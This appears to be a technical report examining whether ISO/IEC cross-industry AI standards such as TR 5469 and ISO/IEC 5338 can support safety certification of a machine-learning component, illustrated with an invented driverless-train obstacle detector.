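# Can cross-industry AI safety standards support the safety certification of machine learning?

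## What would it mean to certify a learned component?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as a valve that opens before a boiler bursts or signalling that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track. Engineers build these systems to published standards, and an independent body often examines the result and issues a certificate. The parent standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Process plants, machine builders and the nuclear industry have their own versions of it.

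These standards assume that someone first writes down what a system must do and that programmers then implement it. A learned component, such as a neural network with fixed weights, gets its behaviour from training data instead. The joint AI committee of the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has written cross-industry standards for such components. These apply to every industry, whereas sector standards cover only one, such as cars, aircraft or railways. Whether the cross-industry standards can support a safety certificate depends first on what that certificate would have to attest.

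### Hazards, safety functions and failures

The basic vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) repeats it for AI. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. No machine is free of all risk, so safety means freedom from intolerable risk, and what counts as tolerable depends on the context and the state of the art. A safety function puts or keeps equipment in a safe state with respect to one specific hazardous event.

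ISO/IEC rank safety functions second, after inherently safe design and before warnings to users. For example, a metro in a sealed tunnel with platform-edge doors has much less need for a device that detects people on the track.

Every safety function has two requirements, what it must do and how dependably it must do it, and the second is called its safety integrity. In the pressure vessel example in IEC (2022), a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, and this function must cut the risk by a factor of 150. Engineers get the first requirement from a hazard analysis and the second from a risk assessment.

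A safety function can fail randomly or systematically. Random hardware failures come from wear, such as a sticking relay or an ageing sensor. Systematic failures have a deterministic cause in the design, manufacture or procedures, and only a change to one of these removes them. Software bugs and omissions from the specification are both systematic. According to an IEC overview, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random failures, and attention moved to systematic ones as systems grew more complex. The overview also reproduces a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them, and in design and implementation in 15%. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, but the ranking of causes matters for certifying a learned component.

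A network with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same image, apart from small rounding differences between processors. If it overlooks a person in a grey coat at dusk, it will overlook them in that image every time, and the cause lies in the data or the training. This is a systematic failure by the definition above, so the terms of functional safety still apply to a learned component. Engineers usually control systematic failures by reviewing a specification and tracing the code back to it. Machine learning takes away this remedy because its development, as ISO/IEC observe, depends less on a specification and more on the data. The safety researcher Peter Ladkin argues in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose internal workings are hard to analyse.

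### The four integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades the required dependability of a safety function into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. How an engineer reads the scale depends on how often the function has to act. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) sets out the three modes in the standard:

- In low demand mode the function acts only when something calls for it, and that happens no more than once a year. The relief valve is a typical case.
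- In high demand mode it also waits for a call, but the calls come more than once a year.
- In continuous mode the function holds the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives the examples of burner control in a furnace and fly-by-wire control of an aircraft.

A broken relief valve harms nobody until the pressure rises, and a test may find the fault before then. By contrast, a dangerous failure in a fly-by-wire system creates a hazard immediately unless something else intervenes. The standard therefore limits the average probability of failure on demand for low demand functions and, as Omron explains, the number of dangerous failures per hour for the other two modes.

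| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand and continuous) | The same rate as one failure in | Probability of failure per call (low demand) | Risk reduction factor (low demand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 114,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
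| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the train maker Alstom, gives the hourly bands, and the IEC overview gives the risk reduction factors. The years are conversions at 8,760 hours of operation a year, and the probability per call is the inverse of the risk reduction factor. If an accident would kill one person every 10 years without protection, a SIL 1 function with a risk reduction factor of 80 would reduce that to one death every 800 years, but would not make the accident less severe.

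The two scales agree at the boundary between the modes, which is one call a year. That is about 10⁻⁴ calls an hour, so a function that fails on one call in a hundred allows roughly 10⁻⁶ hazardous events an hour. Each of these failure rates is the dividing line between SIL 1 and SIL 2 on its own scale.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare these numbers with the typical target of 80 to 99% accuracy for AI models and conclude that the models fall short. But accuracy is measured per image, while a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour, and an error on one image can be harmless if the detector finds the obstacle in the next. Still, a detector that examines ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour, and SIL 4 allows at most one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours. Under any plausible conversion between the two measures, 99% accuracy is far from meeting that limit.

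Nobody can measure a rate of systematic failure the way a laboratory measures the wear of relays, so the safety integrity level (SIL) of software is largely a judgement about how people made it. As the SIL rises, IEC 61508 requires more rigour in project management, staff competence, and the techniques it prescribes for each phase of the safety life cycle, from first concept to later modification.

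### An illustrative example: the driverless train

This report uses one invented example throughout. A driverless suburban train runs at ground level on a fenced line at up to 80 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not in snow or dense fog. These are the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). A camera at the front sends images to a neural network whose weights are fixed. The network reports whether a person, a vehicle or another large object is in the train's path. When it reports one, a conventional controller applies the emergency brake.

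The hazard is an obstacle in front of a moving train, the hazardous event is the collision, and the safe state is standstill. With a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the train needs about 250 metres to stop from full speed, and every second of processing adds 22 metres, so a detector that takes one second has to recognise a person at about 270 metres. Missing an obstacle is a dangerous failure, while a false alarm is mostly a nuisance. False alarms still carry some risk, because standing passengers can fall when the train brakes, and an operator who gets too many will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive.

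Although the network processes images continuously, the safety function acts only when an obstacle appears. The example assumes that each train meets an obstacle more than once a year, which puts the function in high demand mode, where its target is expressed per hour. If better fencing made obstacles rarer, the same detector could fall into low demand mode.

A real project would derive the SIL from its own risk assessment, so the example does not specify one. For a sense of the range, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking of signals and points has SIL 4 and the management of the vehicle doors has SIL 3. They also say that railways do not currently use AI for tasks on which lives depend, such as dealing with an obstacle on the rails.

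It is difficult to write a complete requirement for a learned component. "Open within 2 seconds at 2.6 bar" is complete, and a tester can check it with a gauge and a clock. "Brake for a person on the track" is clear to any human reader, but nobody can specify in pixel values what a person at 270 metres looks like in the rain, so the training images serve as that part of the requirement.

The weights are fixed because a network that kept learning in service would drift from the behaviour the engineers had tested. ISO/IEC raise this problem in their introduction.

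### What a certificate attests

Certification is a form of conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) defines as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation. The maker (first party), a buyer or user (second party), or someone independent of both (third party) can carry out the check, but only a third party's attestation is a certificate. It attests that an independent body compared the object with stated requirements and found them fulfilled, not that the object is safe in general. ERA's *Scope of certification*, from the EU's railway agency, reproduces a definition in which the scope of a product certificate identifies the product, the certification scheme and the standard, including its publication date.

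ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains that independent, largely private bodies issue them under their own names and are responsible for them. An accreditation body may confirm that a certification body is competent, though ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory. In functional safety, the best-known certifiers are the TÜV organisations, technical inspection companies of German origin. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), they assess "compliant items", components that a manufacturer can then reuse in several industries. A compliant item has no SIL of its own, because a SIL belongs to a whole safety function, from sensor to brake. A designer can therefore learn from the certificate only what the item is fit to contribute to such a function.

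The word "certified" covers very different objects. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former world association of accreditation bodies, lists products, processes, systems and persons. Applied to the train:

- A product certificate would concern this detector, with these weights, in this ODD. After retraining it would be a different product.
- A process certificate would concern the way the supplier collects images, trains networks and tests them. A sound process can still turn out a network that misses people in grey coats.
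- A management system certificate would concern the supplier as an organisation, with its policies, responsibilities and internal audits. ISO 9001, on quality management, is the familiar case. A company can hold such a certificate without having built a detector at all.
- A personal certificate would show that one of the engineers has demonstrated a stated competence, for instance in functional safety.

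A passenger has reason to care about the product certificate. Process and company certificates are relevant to it, because an assessor working to IEC 61508 judges the competence of the staff and the discipline of the development as well as the finished software. Good process is part of the evidence that a product is safe, but a certificate for the process or the company cannot replace a judgement on the detector.

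### Which documents contain requirements

If certifying an object means comparing it with stated requirements, those requirements must be written first. In standards, requirements are normative text, which anyone claiming to follow the document must fulfil. Informative text gives explanation and advice and is not binding. The rules that ISO/IEC (2026) set for their own committees determine which kinds of document may contain each kind of text.

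| Document | Can it contain requirements? | What publication takes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report (TR) | No; nor recommendations or permissions | Simple majority of the committee members voting |
| Publicly available specification (PAS) | Yes | Simple majority; after six years at most, conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical specification (TS) | Yes | Two-thirds majority |
| International Standard | Yes | Enquiry and approval stages among the national standards bodies |
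| Harmonised standard | Yes | A European standard, plus a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal |

Products that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to conform to EU law. Gofore points out that IEC 61508 itself is not harmonised under any EU directive.

TR 5469, the cross-industry document most relevant to the train detector, is a technical report. It gives advice but sets no requirements that a supplier could conform to, so no certification body can meaningfully certify a detector against it.

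Being a full International Standard does not by itself make a document suitable for certification. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, is an International Standard but contains only guidance, and according to the notice in *It's crystal clear* (2010), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), any certification to it is a misuse. Even where requirements exist, there may be competing ones, because ISO and IEC allow technical specifications with different technical solutions as long as none conflicts with an International Standard.

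Ladkin observes that courts take even informative IEC documents as guidance to how the profession sees the state of its practice, so a supplier who ignored TR 5469 might have to explain that after an accident. A technical report could also become a basis for certification. Under ISO/IEC vocabulary, a certification body may own a certification scheme, which identifies the requirements. Such a body could turn the report's advice into its own checklist and certify against that. The certificate would be worth only as much as the checklist and the reasoning behind it, even if it cited the technical report.

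A technical specification in preparation, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set proper requirements for AI in safety-related functions, for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute DIN's project notice for the first part. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute ISS. IEC 61508 is also under revision. The current edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next.

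The question about the train detector therefore has two parts. The first is whether the general documents on AI are sufficient for an assessor, given the detector and its evidence, to arrive at a product certificate for the safety function. The second is whether they are a useful foundation, supplying definitions, methods and kinds of evidence from which a railway standard or a single project's safety argument could derive checkable requirements. The answers can differ. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues find existing laws and standards insufficient to give clear guidelines for safety-critical AI on railways, yet they take their definitions of robustness and explainability from those same cross-industry standards. They work for a manufacturer that would gain from clearer rules, but their complaint is specific enough to test against each document.

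## How does ISO/IEC TR 5469 fit learning into functional safety?

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software, but a neural network lacks most of what the standard requires. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC wrote TR 5469 to address this problem. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of workshop slides from the drafting stage, reports that the committee worked in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508-3. TR 5469 is mainly about AI inside a safety function, as in the train detector. It also covers conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that engineers use to develop safety functions.

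### What IEC 61508-3 expects of software

IEC 61508-3 lists techniques for each step from the safety requirement through design and code to the tests. Forward traceability shows that every requirement is covered in the design and the tests, and backward traceability shows that each design decision is based on a requirement. Coding rules limit risky constructs such as pointers and interrupts, and structural tests run every statement and branch. For the pressure vessel valve, an assessor can find the line of code that compares the pressure with 2.6 bar, read the requirement it implements and look up the test that covers it.

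The train detector has no line of code that defines a person. An assessor can review the code that multiplies the matrices, but the same code would run a network that recognises cats. What the detector knows about people is in its weights, which nobody wrote. ISO/IEC list five problems that follow for verification and validation:

- There is no specification before training. The choice of training images and of the loss function, which scores the network's errors, takes its place, so there are no individual statements to trace.
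- Engineers cannot separate one behaviour from another. In conventional software each identified risk has its own countermeasure, which they can test alone. If the supplier adds images of people lying on the track, nobody can be certain what the network learns from them, and the new images may change how well it recognises people who are standing.
- Tests cover less. Conventional tests follow either the structure of the problem or the structure of the program, and the two correspond to some degree. In a trained network they do not.
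- The output is hard to predict. The calculation is deterministic, but the surroundings of a train vary so much that the results look random.
- Conditions drift away from the training data. New lamps along the line, or a replacement camera with different properties, can make a tested network worse without any change to its weights.

Most of the items on this list result from the missing specification. If engineers could fully describe what a person at 270 metres looks like, they could also design separate countermeasures, derive complete tests and notice when the images no longer matched the description.

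### Does IEC 61508 forbid AI?

ISO/IEC say that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some, which they do not name, explicitly forbid it. IEC 61508-3 is reputed to forbid AI because a single row in its table of software architecture techniques lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" for SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4.

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), a paper on critical infrastructure, reads this row broadly. It takes IEC 61508 to advise against any AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software less correct, understandable, predictable and testable. The paper finds the standards for railway software (EN 50128), the process industry and machinery just as rigid, and counts nuclear power and avionics as areas where AI is banned at high integrity levels. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, is an exception only because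 it does not mention AI.

Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certifier TÜV Rheinland, read the row more narrowly in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They quote Part 7 of the standard, which describes the AI in this row as a means of forecasting faults, correcting them and supporting maintenance. The next row, on software that reconfigures itself while running, is also marked "not recommended". Both rows concern a control system that changes its own behaviour after a fault and so becomes unpredictable. The row does not apply to a network that detects obstacles, because the network is not reacting to a fault in the controller.

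The narrow reading fits the text better. The row names fault correction, and the explanation in Part 7 gives as an advantage of AI that its rules "might be derived directly from the specifications". That describes older, rule-based expert systems, which are almost the opposite of trained networks. According to ISO/IEC, the row is under review for a future edition of IEC 61508-3.

However, the narrow reading helps a supplier little, because the network must still meet all the other requirements of IEC 61508-3. Braband and Schäbe accept that the standard requires predictable behaviour and propose that, for AI, predictable should mean statistically predictable. The network's errors would then count towards the dangerous random failures that the SIL allows.

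Despite appearances, this is compatible with the view that the errors of a network with fixed weights are systematic failures. Whether the network errs on a given image is fixed, but the images the train encounters vary by chance, so the number of misses in a year is a statistical quantity. ISO/IEC cite the paper as an example of such an analysis, but add that the statistics hold only if the test data resemble the data in service.

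### Three technology classes

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI along two axes, which ISO/IEC present as only one example of a classification scheme. The first axis, the technology class, describes how far existing functional safety standards reach:

- Class I: developers can build and review the technology with existing standards.
- Class II: existing standards cover the technology only in part, but developers can identify further requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
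- Class III: existing standards do not cover the technology, and nobody knows of methods that would make up for this.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides a component into technology elements, including the processor, machine code, libraries, compilers and trained model, and these elements can belong to different classes. In the train detector, the C++ library that does the arithmetic is ordinary software and belongs to Class I, while the network belongs to Class II or III. A bug in the library could corrupt any network that used it, but ordinary reviews and tests can find such a bug.

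A model trained on data can still belong to Class I. For example, engineers might use a machine learning algorithm to fit a formula with two coefficients to brake tests, so that it gives the stopping distance for any speed. They can check the coefficients against the physics, so ISO/IEC would allow the existing life cycle for such a model. They cannot check a network with millions of weights this way. The class therefore depends on whether people can understand the result, and ISO/IEC note that a model whose behaviour became completely explainable would in theory move to Class I.

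The boundary between Class II and Class III is less definite because it depends on whether suitable methods exist. A network can move from Class III to Class II when someone publishes a better test, without any change to the network. A supplier and an assessor can also disagree about whether the known methods are good enough, and TR 5469 has no rule for settling the disagreement.

### Six usage levels

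The second axis, the usage level, describes the role of the AI in the system. The last column applies it to the driverless train.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the train |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system; automated decisions by the AI are possible | A network whose report triggers the emergency brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but without automated decisions, as in diagnostics | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
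| B1 | Used only during development; the function developed with it can make automated decisions | A learning program that tunes the thresholds of the brake controller before delivery |
| B2 | Used only during development; no automated decisions are possible | A program that sorts test footage by weather |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | A network that slows the train near crowded places, so that the emergency brake has to act less often |
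| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it, so that it has no effect on it | A network on its own computer that counts passengers |

For Class I, existing standards apply at every level. For Class II, each level from A1 to C needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which combines existing concepts with the methods that ISO/IEC review in the rest of the document. Class III cannot be used at levels A1 to C for now, because no suitable methods are known. All three classes can be used at level D, because the separation protects the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which a model may keep learning in service.

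This table gives limited help with Class II. A developer learns that extra requirements are necessary but not which ones, and the wording is the same for a network that applies the brake and one that only affects how often the brake has to act. The table also omits SILs, so a SIL 1 detector and a SIL 4 detector share a cell. ISO/IEC say elsewhere that the level of safety a system needs does not depend on whether it uses AI, which is right because the hazard is the same. But a higher SIL requires stronger evidence, and the classification does not indicate how much stronger.

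### Where the train detector belongs

The network's report leads directly to braking, so the detector is at level A1. Its weights are fixed, which satisfies the condition on learning. The closest published precedent is one of two worked examples in Annex B of TR 5469, a warehouse robot that carries materials. Its cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates how far away everything is. Conventional software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional view and stops the motor if anything is too close. ISO/IEC place the network at level A1 and in Class II, and leave all the other parts to existing standards. On the train, likewise, the brake controller and the brake are conventional, and only the network and its output need new methods.

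A supplier may prefer to move the AI to a less demanding level. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) does this for ships that take on compressed hydrogen. The AI system estimates the rate of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration becomes dangerous. A separate conventional controller shuts everything down when the gas reaches the lower flammability limit. The paper assigns the AI system to level D because this shutdown does not depend on it. On a public set of experimental data, the average error of the forecast concentration was about 0.018, while the sensor precision was 0.01.

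But level C seems to fit the definitions better, because the forecasts are supposed to make emergency shutdowns rarer, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. At level C, a Class II model has to meet additional requirements and stay frozen after training, whereas at level D existing concepts are enough and the model may keep learning. If researchers trying to follow the guidance can choose the wrong level, an assessor cannot accept a supplier's usage level without checking it.

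For the train, either level would require another device to detect obstacles and apply the brake. Without one, the detector remains at A1, and its supplier has to show that it belongs in Class II.

### From properties to acceptance criteria

To make that case, TR 5469 offers the three-stage realisation principle. The first stage is data acquisition. The second is the induction of knowledge from data and human expertise, which includes training. The third is processing and the generation of outputs. For the detector, the stages are collecting the images, training the network on them and running it on the train. They are separate from the AI life cycle, which TR 5469 covers in another clause and maps to the IEC 61508 life cycle in Annex D. The three stages are meant to bring the data into the safety analysis alongside the software.

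At each stage, developers choose the properties the system should have, identify the questions each property raises, select methods to answer them, and derive acceptance criteria from those methods. In the warehouse example, one property is verifiability, and one of its questions is how to assess the network's performance. To answer it, the developers define what counts as a correct output and which range of inputs they will evaluate. The acceptance criteria are performance indicators at the level of pixels, single images, sequences of images and the whole data set.

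The choice of indicator matters for the train. Suppose the detector has ten images to recognise a person. Missing the person in three images may be harmless, but missing them in all ten is a dangerous failure. An indicator for single images would count both cases as the same kind of error, so an indicator for sequences is needed to distinguish them.

Much of the advice concerns the link between the data and the hazard analysis. ISO/IEC give four questions for the test data, which look like this for the train:

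- Does every hazardous scenario from the analysis, such as a person on the track at dusk, appear in the data?
- Does the data for this scenario include all reasonable variations, for instance in clothing and posture?
- Is there enough data for each variation, and is it diverse enough?
- Does the network give stable answers when an image changes in ways that a human would consider irrelevant?

The second question quickly leads to large numbers. Suppose the supplier distinguishes four distances, three kinds of light, three postures, three kinds of clothing, and dry or wet weather. Four kinds of scene are enough to include every value at least once. Covering every pair of values takes at least 12 kinds of scene, every triple at least 36, and every full combination 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216. Each kind of scene needs many images.

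Annex C, which draws on a guideline from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, grades such measures for low, middle and high requirements. Coverage of pairs belongs to the middle grade. For the high grade, developers set their own coverage standard according to the severity of the risk. The annex does not connect the grades to SILs, so a supplier with a SIL 2 function would have to guess which grade applies.

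Together, the individual criteria must support an overall argument that the risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC require nothing here, but they suggest presenting this argument as an assurance case and name several general principles that it should agree with. One is ALARP, under which the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. Another is GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. The driverless train would be compared with a human driver, so the supplier would need to know how often drivers fail to see people on the track.

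TR 5469 contains no thresholds for any of this. The warehouse example includes "image level KPIs" (key performance indicators) but no figure that a network must reach. The other worked example, a car's camera system, covers only one property at one stage. Two people label each image and a third checks a random 10%, and the methods for specifying the data set are "manual curation" and "active learning". Based on such lists, ISO/IEC put both networks in Class II.

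An assessor should therefore treat Class II as a claim that the supplier still has to prove. The examples show which questions the proof should cover, and a railway supplier could reuse most of these questions. However, the examples are not evidence that the named methods reduce risk by the amount required for a SIL.

### Which IEC 61508-3 techniques carry over

Annex A comments on the use of each IEC 61508-3 software technique for AI. Formally it covers only Class I elements, but many comments distinguish general elements, such as libraries, from elements that depend on the use case, by which ISO/IEC mean the models.

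| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | ISO/IEC's comment | On the train detector |
|---|---|---|
| Error detecting codes | Applicable | They reveal a corrupted bit in the stored weights |
| Black box testing | Applicable | Testers compare the answers with the labels on the images |
| Impact analysis of changes | Applicable, with attention to the operating context | A new camera calls for a new analysis even if the network stays the same |
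| Graceful degradation | Applicable when the certainty of an output falls | The train slows down when the network is unsure |
| Coding standards | Applicable to libraries, very difficult for models | Reviewers can check the arithmetic code but not the weights |
| Limits on module size | Applicable in a new form, for example as limits on nodes, connections or layers | Lines of code say little about a network |
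| Formal proof | Possible for portions, hardly for the whole application | A proof may cover the arithmetic, but not the recognition of people |

Structural coverage can be applied to machine learning, but it can lose its value there. IEC 61508-3 recommends tests that execute 100% of a program's statements and branches. This is demanding in ordinary software, because each special case has its own branch and needs its own test. ISO/IEC note that a neural network typically has no branching statements. Processing a single image runs practically all the code, so a supplier could report full coverage after one test. ISO/IEC concede that the measure is less expressive here and that covering the range of possible inputs remains difficult.

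Traceability is a harder case. ISO/IEC admit that "detect all pedestrians" is hard to define completely when deriving software requirements from system requirements, and they give a person in a wheelchair as an example. As a solution, they point to existing standards for protective sensors, which break the detection of people down into measurable functions. These standards require a certain number of pixels or samples to return a value within a stated tolerance. On the train, such a requirement could specify how many pixels a person must occupy at 270 metres. This would ensure image quality, but the step from those pixels to the answer "person" would still be unspecified.

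For the later steps, from software requirements to architecture, design and tests, the comment is only that traceability is applicable. This is true of the libraries, but for the network it contradicts the first of the five problems above, which is that training data replaces the individual statements an engineer would trace. A supplier who relied on the annex alone could tick this row for the whole detector and miss the main difficulty.

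At least one comment is too strict. IEC 61508-3 recommends software that keeps no memory of earlier inputs, because testers can then examine each input on its own. ISO/IEC TR 5469 calls this technique inappropriate for AI elements without giving a reason. But a network that processes each image separately keeps no such memory, so the technique suits it well.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes between tools for training a network and tools for using it. Developers train networks with off-the-shelf software such as TensorFlow, which is difficult to certify. TensorRT, which converts a trained network into a form that runs on the vehicle's computer, is certified, according to ISO/IEC. A certified converter is useful because it adds no errors, but it preserves every error the network learned in training.

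The annex makes it easier to assess everything around the network. An assessor who knows IEC 61508 can use the annex to divide the work and apply familiar techniques to the libraries, the hardware and the handling of changes. But it offers mainly black-box testing for the weights.

### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin objects to how TR 5469 describes an AI system. In the wording he quotes, the model contains knowledge about the application, and an algorithm uses this knowledge to produce a result such as a prediction. He compares the model to an oracle and the algorithm to a conventional program that queries it. On this view, the algorithm resembles a software library, and the methods of IEC 61508 can deal with it.

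Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control, in which a network adjusts the commands to a machine. After an airliner lost all its flight controls in 1989, NASA equipped an MD-11 to fly on engine thrust alone. The crew used the normal controls, and a neural network translated their inputs into thrust commands and kept adapting during flight. The controller in such an aircraft contains the network instead of querying it as an oracle. It sends commands, not predictions, and a wrong command can directly cause harm. Ladkin concludes that the considerations of TR 5469 do not apply to adaptive control as they stand. He adds that the document does not define its two central terms, "model" and "algorithm".

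Part of this no longer holds for the edition published in 2024. Ladkin cites that edition, but his quotations differ from its text, and in one place he calls it a draft. In the published text, the two parts are the model and its parameters. Training produces the parameters, which contain the knowledge, and the model computes an output from them and the input. IEC 61508's methods can handle the model's implementation, but the parameters are the "major challenge". NASA's controller fits this description, with the network's structure as the model and its weights as the parameters. The published edition also adds a definition of "AI model".

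His conclusion about adaptive control still holds, but for other reasons. The classification allows learning in service only at level D, so it excludes a controller that keeps adapting and can crash the aircraft. ISO/IEC also state that their three-stage diagram omits the feedback loops of systems closely tied into decisions. These limits do not affect the train detector, because its weights are fixed and it sends its output to a conventional controller.

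The complaint about terms is also still partly valid. "Algorithm" has no definition, and "AI model" is defined broadly as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system or of data. In one passage the model excludes its parameters, but elsewhere ISO/IEC refer to "trained models", which include them. This is a practical problem for certification because a certificate that covers "the model" in the narrow sense could appear to remain valid after retraining, although the weights, and therefore the behaviour, have changed. Such ambiguities could also matter in a dispute after an accident, since Ladkin remarks that courts may treat informative documents as the state of practice.

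Ladkin proposes three properties of his own for assessing a model. A model is precise if the questions it answers have definite answers in the real world, accurate if its answers are right, and traceable if it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies them. The train detector is not fully precise, because it is unclear whether a person standing just beside the rails is "in the train's path", but it may still be accurate. He argues that for safety it is enough to know which questions the system will put to the model and to show that the model answers those accurately. This states the task more clearly than most of TR 5469 does, but he offers no method for showing accuracy, which is the difficult part.

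He also reports that the security researcher Ross Anderson's group found networks in public use whose decisions depend on the order of their training data. Two suppliers with identical images could therefore end up with different detectors. If the training data takes the place of the specification that ISO/IEC describes as missing, it is an incomplete specification, and an assessor has to examine the finished network as well as the data.

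### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

The technical specification that ISO and IEC are preparing has three parts. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* will contain requirements, *Part 2* guidance and *Part 3* example applications. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a notice from the British standards body, describes a joint working group of the AI committee and the IEC subcommittee for functional safety. The functional safety side had only a liaison role in TR 5469.

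No part of TS 22440 appears to be finished, so the text can still change. Parts 1 and 2 entered the work programme on 6 May 2024. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and in October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft under development.

The series still covers the subjects of TR 5469, including AI within safety functions, conventional protection around AI, and AI as a development tool. BSI adds that it will consider how security threats affect safety and will apply to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning.

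In principle that includes agents built on language models, although both worked examples in TR 5469 are camera networks. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan et al., 2026) measures, among other things, how often an agent takes unsafe actions. It maps its framework to ISO standards and the EU AI Act, but excludes robotics and real-time control.

Unlike TR 5469, Part 1 would set requirements that the train detector's supplier could conform to and a certification body could certify against. According to DIN, these requirements will cover terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. Part 1 could therefore settle the meaning of "model" and supply the "appropriate set of requirements" that Class II currently lacks. Suppliers would no longer choose the list of methods an assessor uses to judge them.

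Conforming to Part 1 alone would not be enough, because the safety function, its SIL and the rules for conventional software would still come from the existing functional safety standards. If *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* is right about EN 50128, a railway supplier could satisfy a specification that permits AI in safety functions while the railway software standard still advises against it. The revision of IEC 61508, due in early 2027, may remove the source of this conflict, but the railway standards would also have to change.

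The value of Part 1 will also depend on the kind of requirements it contains. A rule requiring suppliers to define and justify a robustness criterion is easy to check, but a supplier could meet it with a weak criterion and a plausible justification. A rule that fixed the criterion for each SIL would give assessors a much firmer basis for judging a system, but it would be very hard to write one for every industry, because missing an obstacle has different consequences on a train, in a warehouse and in a chemical plant.

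## What do the life cycle standards secure?

TR 5469 leaves the supplier of the train detector to prove that the known methods are good enough for its network. Much of that proof concerns how the supplier works, because IEC 61508 relies on a disciplined life cycle to keep systematic failures out of software. The AI committee's life cycle standard is ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023). Unlike TR 5469, it is an International Standard with requirements, so a supplier can conform to it.

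### The stages of ISO/IEC 5338

ISO/IEC 5338 extends two older standards, one for the life cycle of systems and one for software. It keeps some of their processes unchanged, adds advice on AI to others, and introduces three new ones: knowledge acquisition, AI data engineering and continuous validation. Its example life cycle has eight stages, which a supplier may repeat or overlap, but the standard does not prescribe a fixed life cycle. Annex D of TR 5469 matches the processes within these stages to the phases of IEC 61508. The last column gives the main matches.

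| Stage | On the train detector | Safety phase in IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | The supplier sets requirements, such as the distance at which the detector must recognise a person | Concept, scope and overall safety requirements |
| Design and development | Railway experts explain what matters on the line; the supplier collects and labels images and trains the network | Software design and development |
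| Verification and validation | Testers run the network on images it has not processed before | Validation planning and safety validation |
| Deployment | Technicians install the detector on the trains | Installation and commissioning |
| Operation and monitoring | The trains run, and staff replace faulty cameras | Operation, maintenance and repair |
| Continuous validation | The supplier keeps testing the network in service | System safety validation |
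| Re-evaluation | The supplier decides whether the network still meets its purpose | None of its own; modification and retrofit comes closest |
| Retirement | The operator removes the detector | Decommissioning or disposal |

The advice on requirements is useful for safety because it links performance to conditions, without which a performance figure would be impossible to test. The identical edition published by the Bureau of Indian Standards (2023) gives the example of a model that can tell a cat from a dog in 90% of daytime photographs that show the whole animal.

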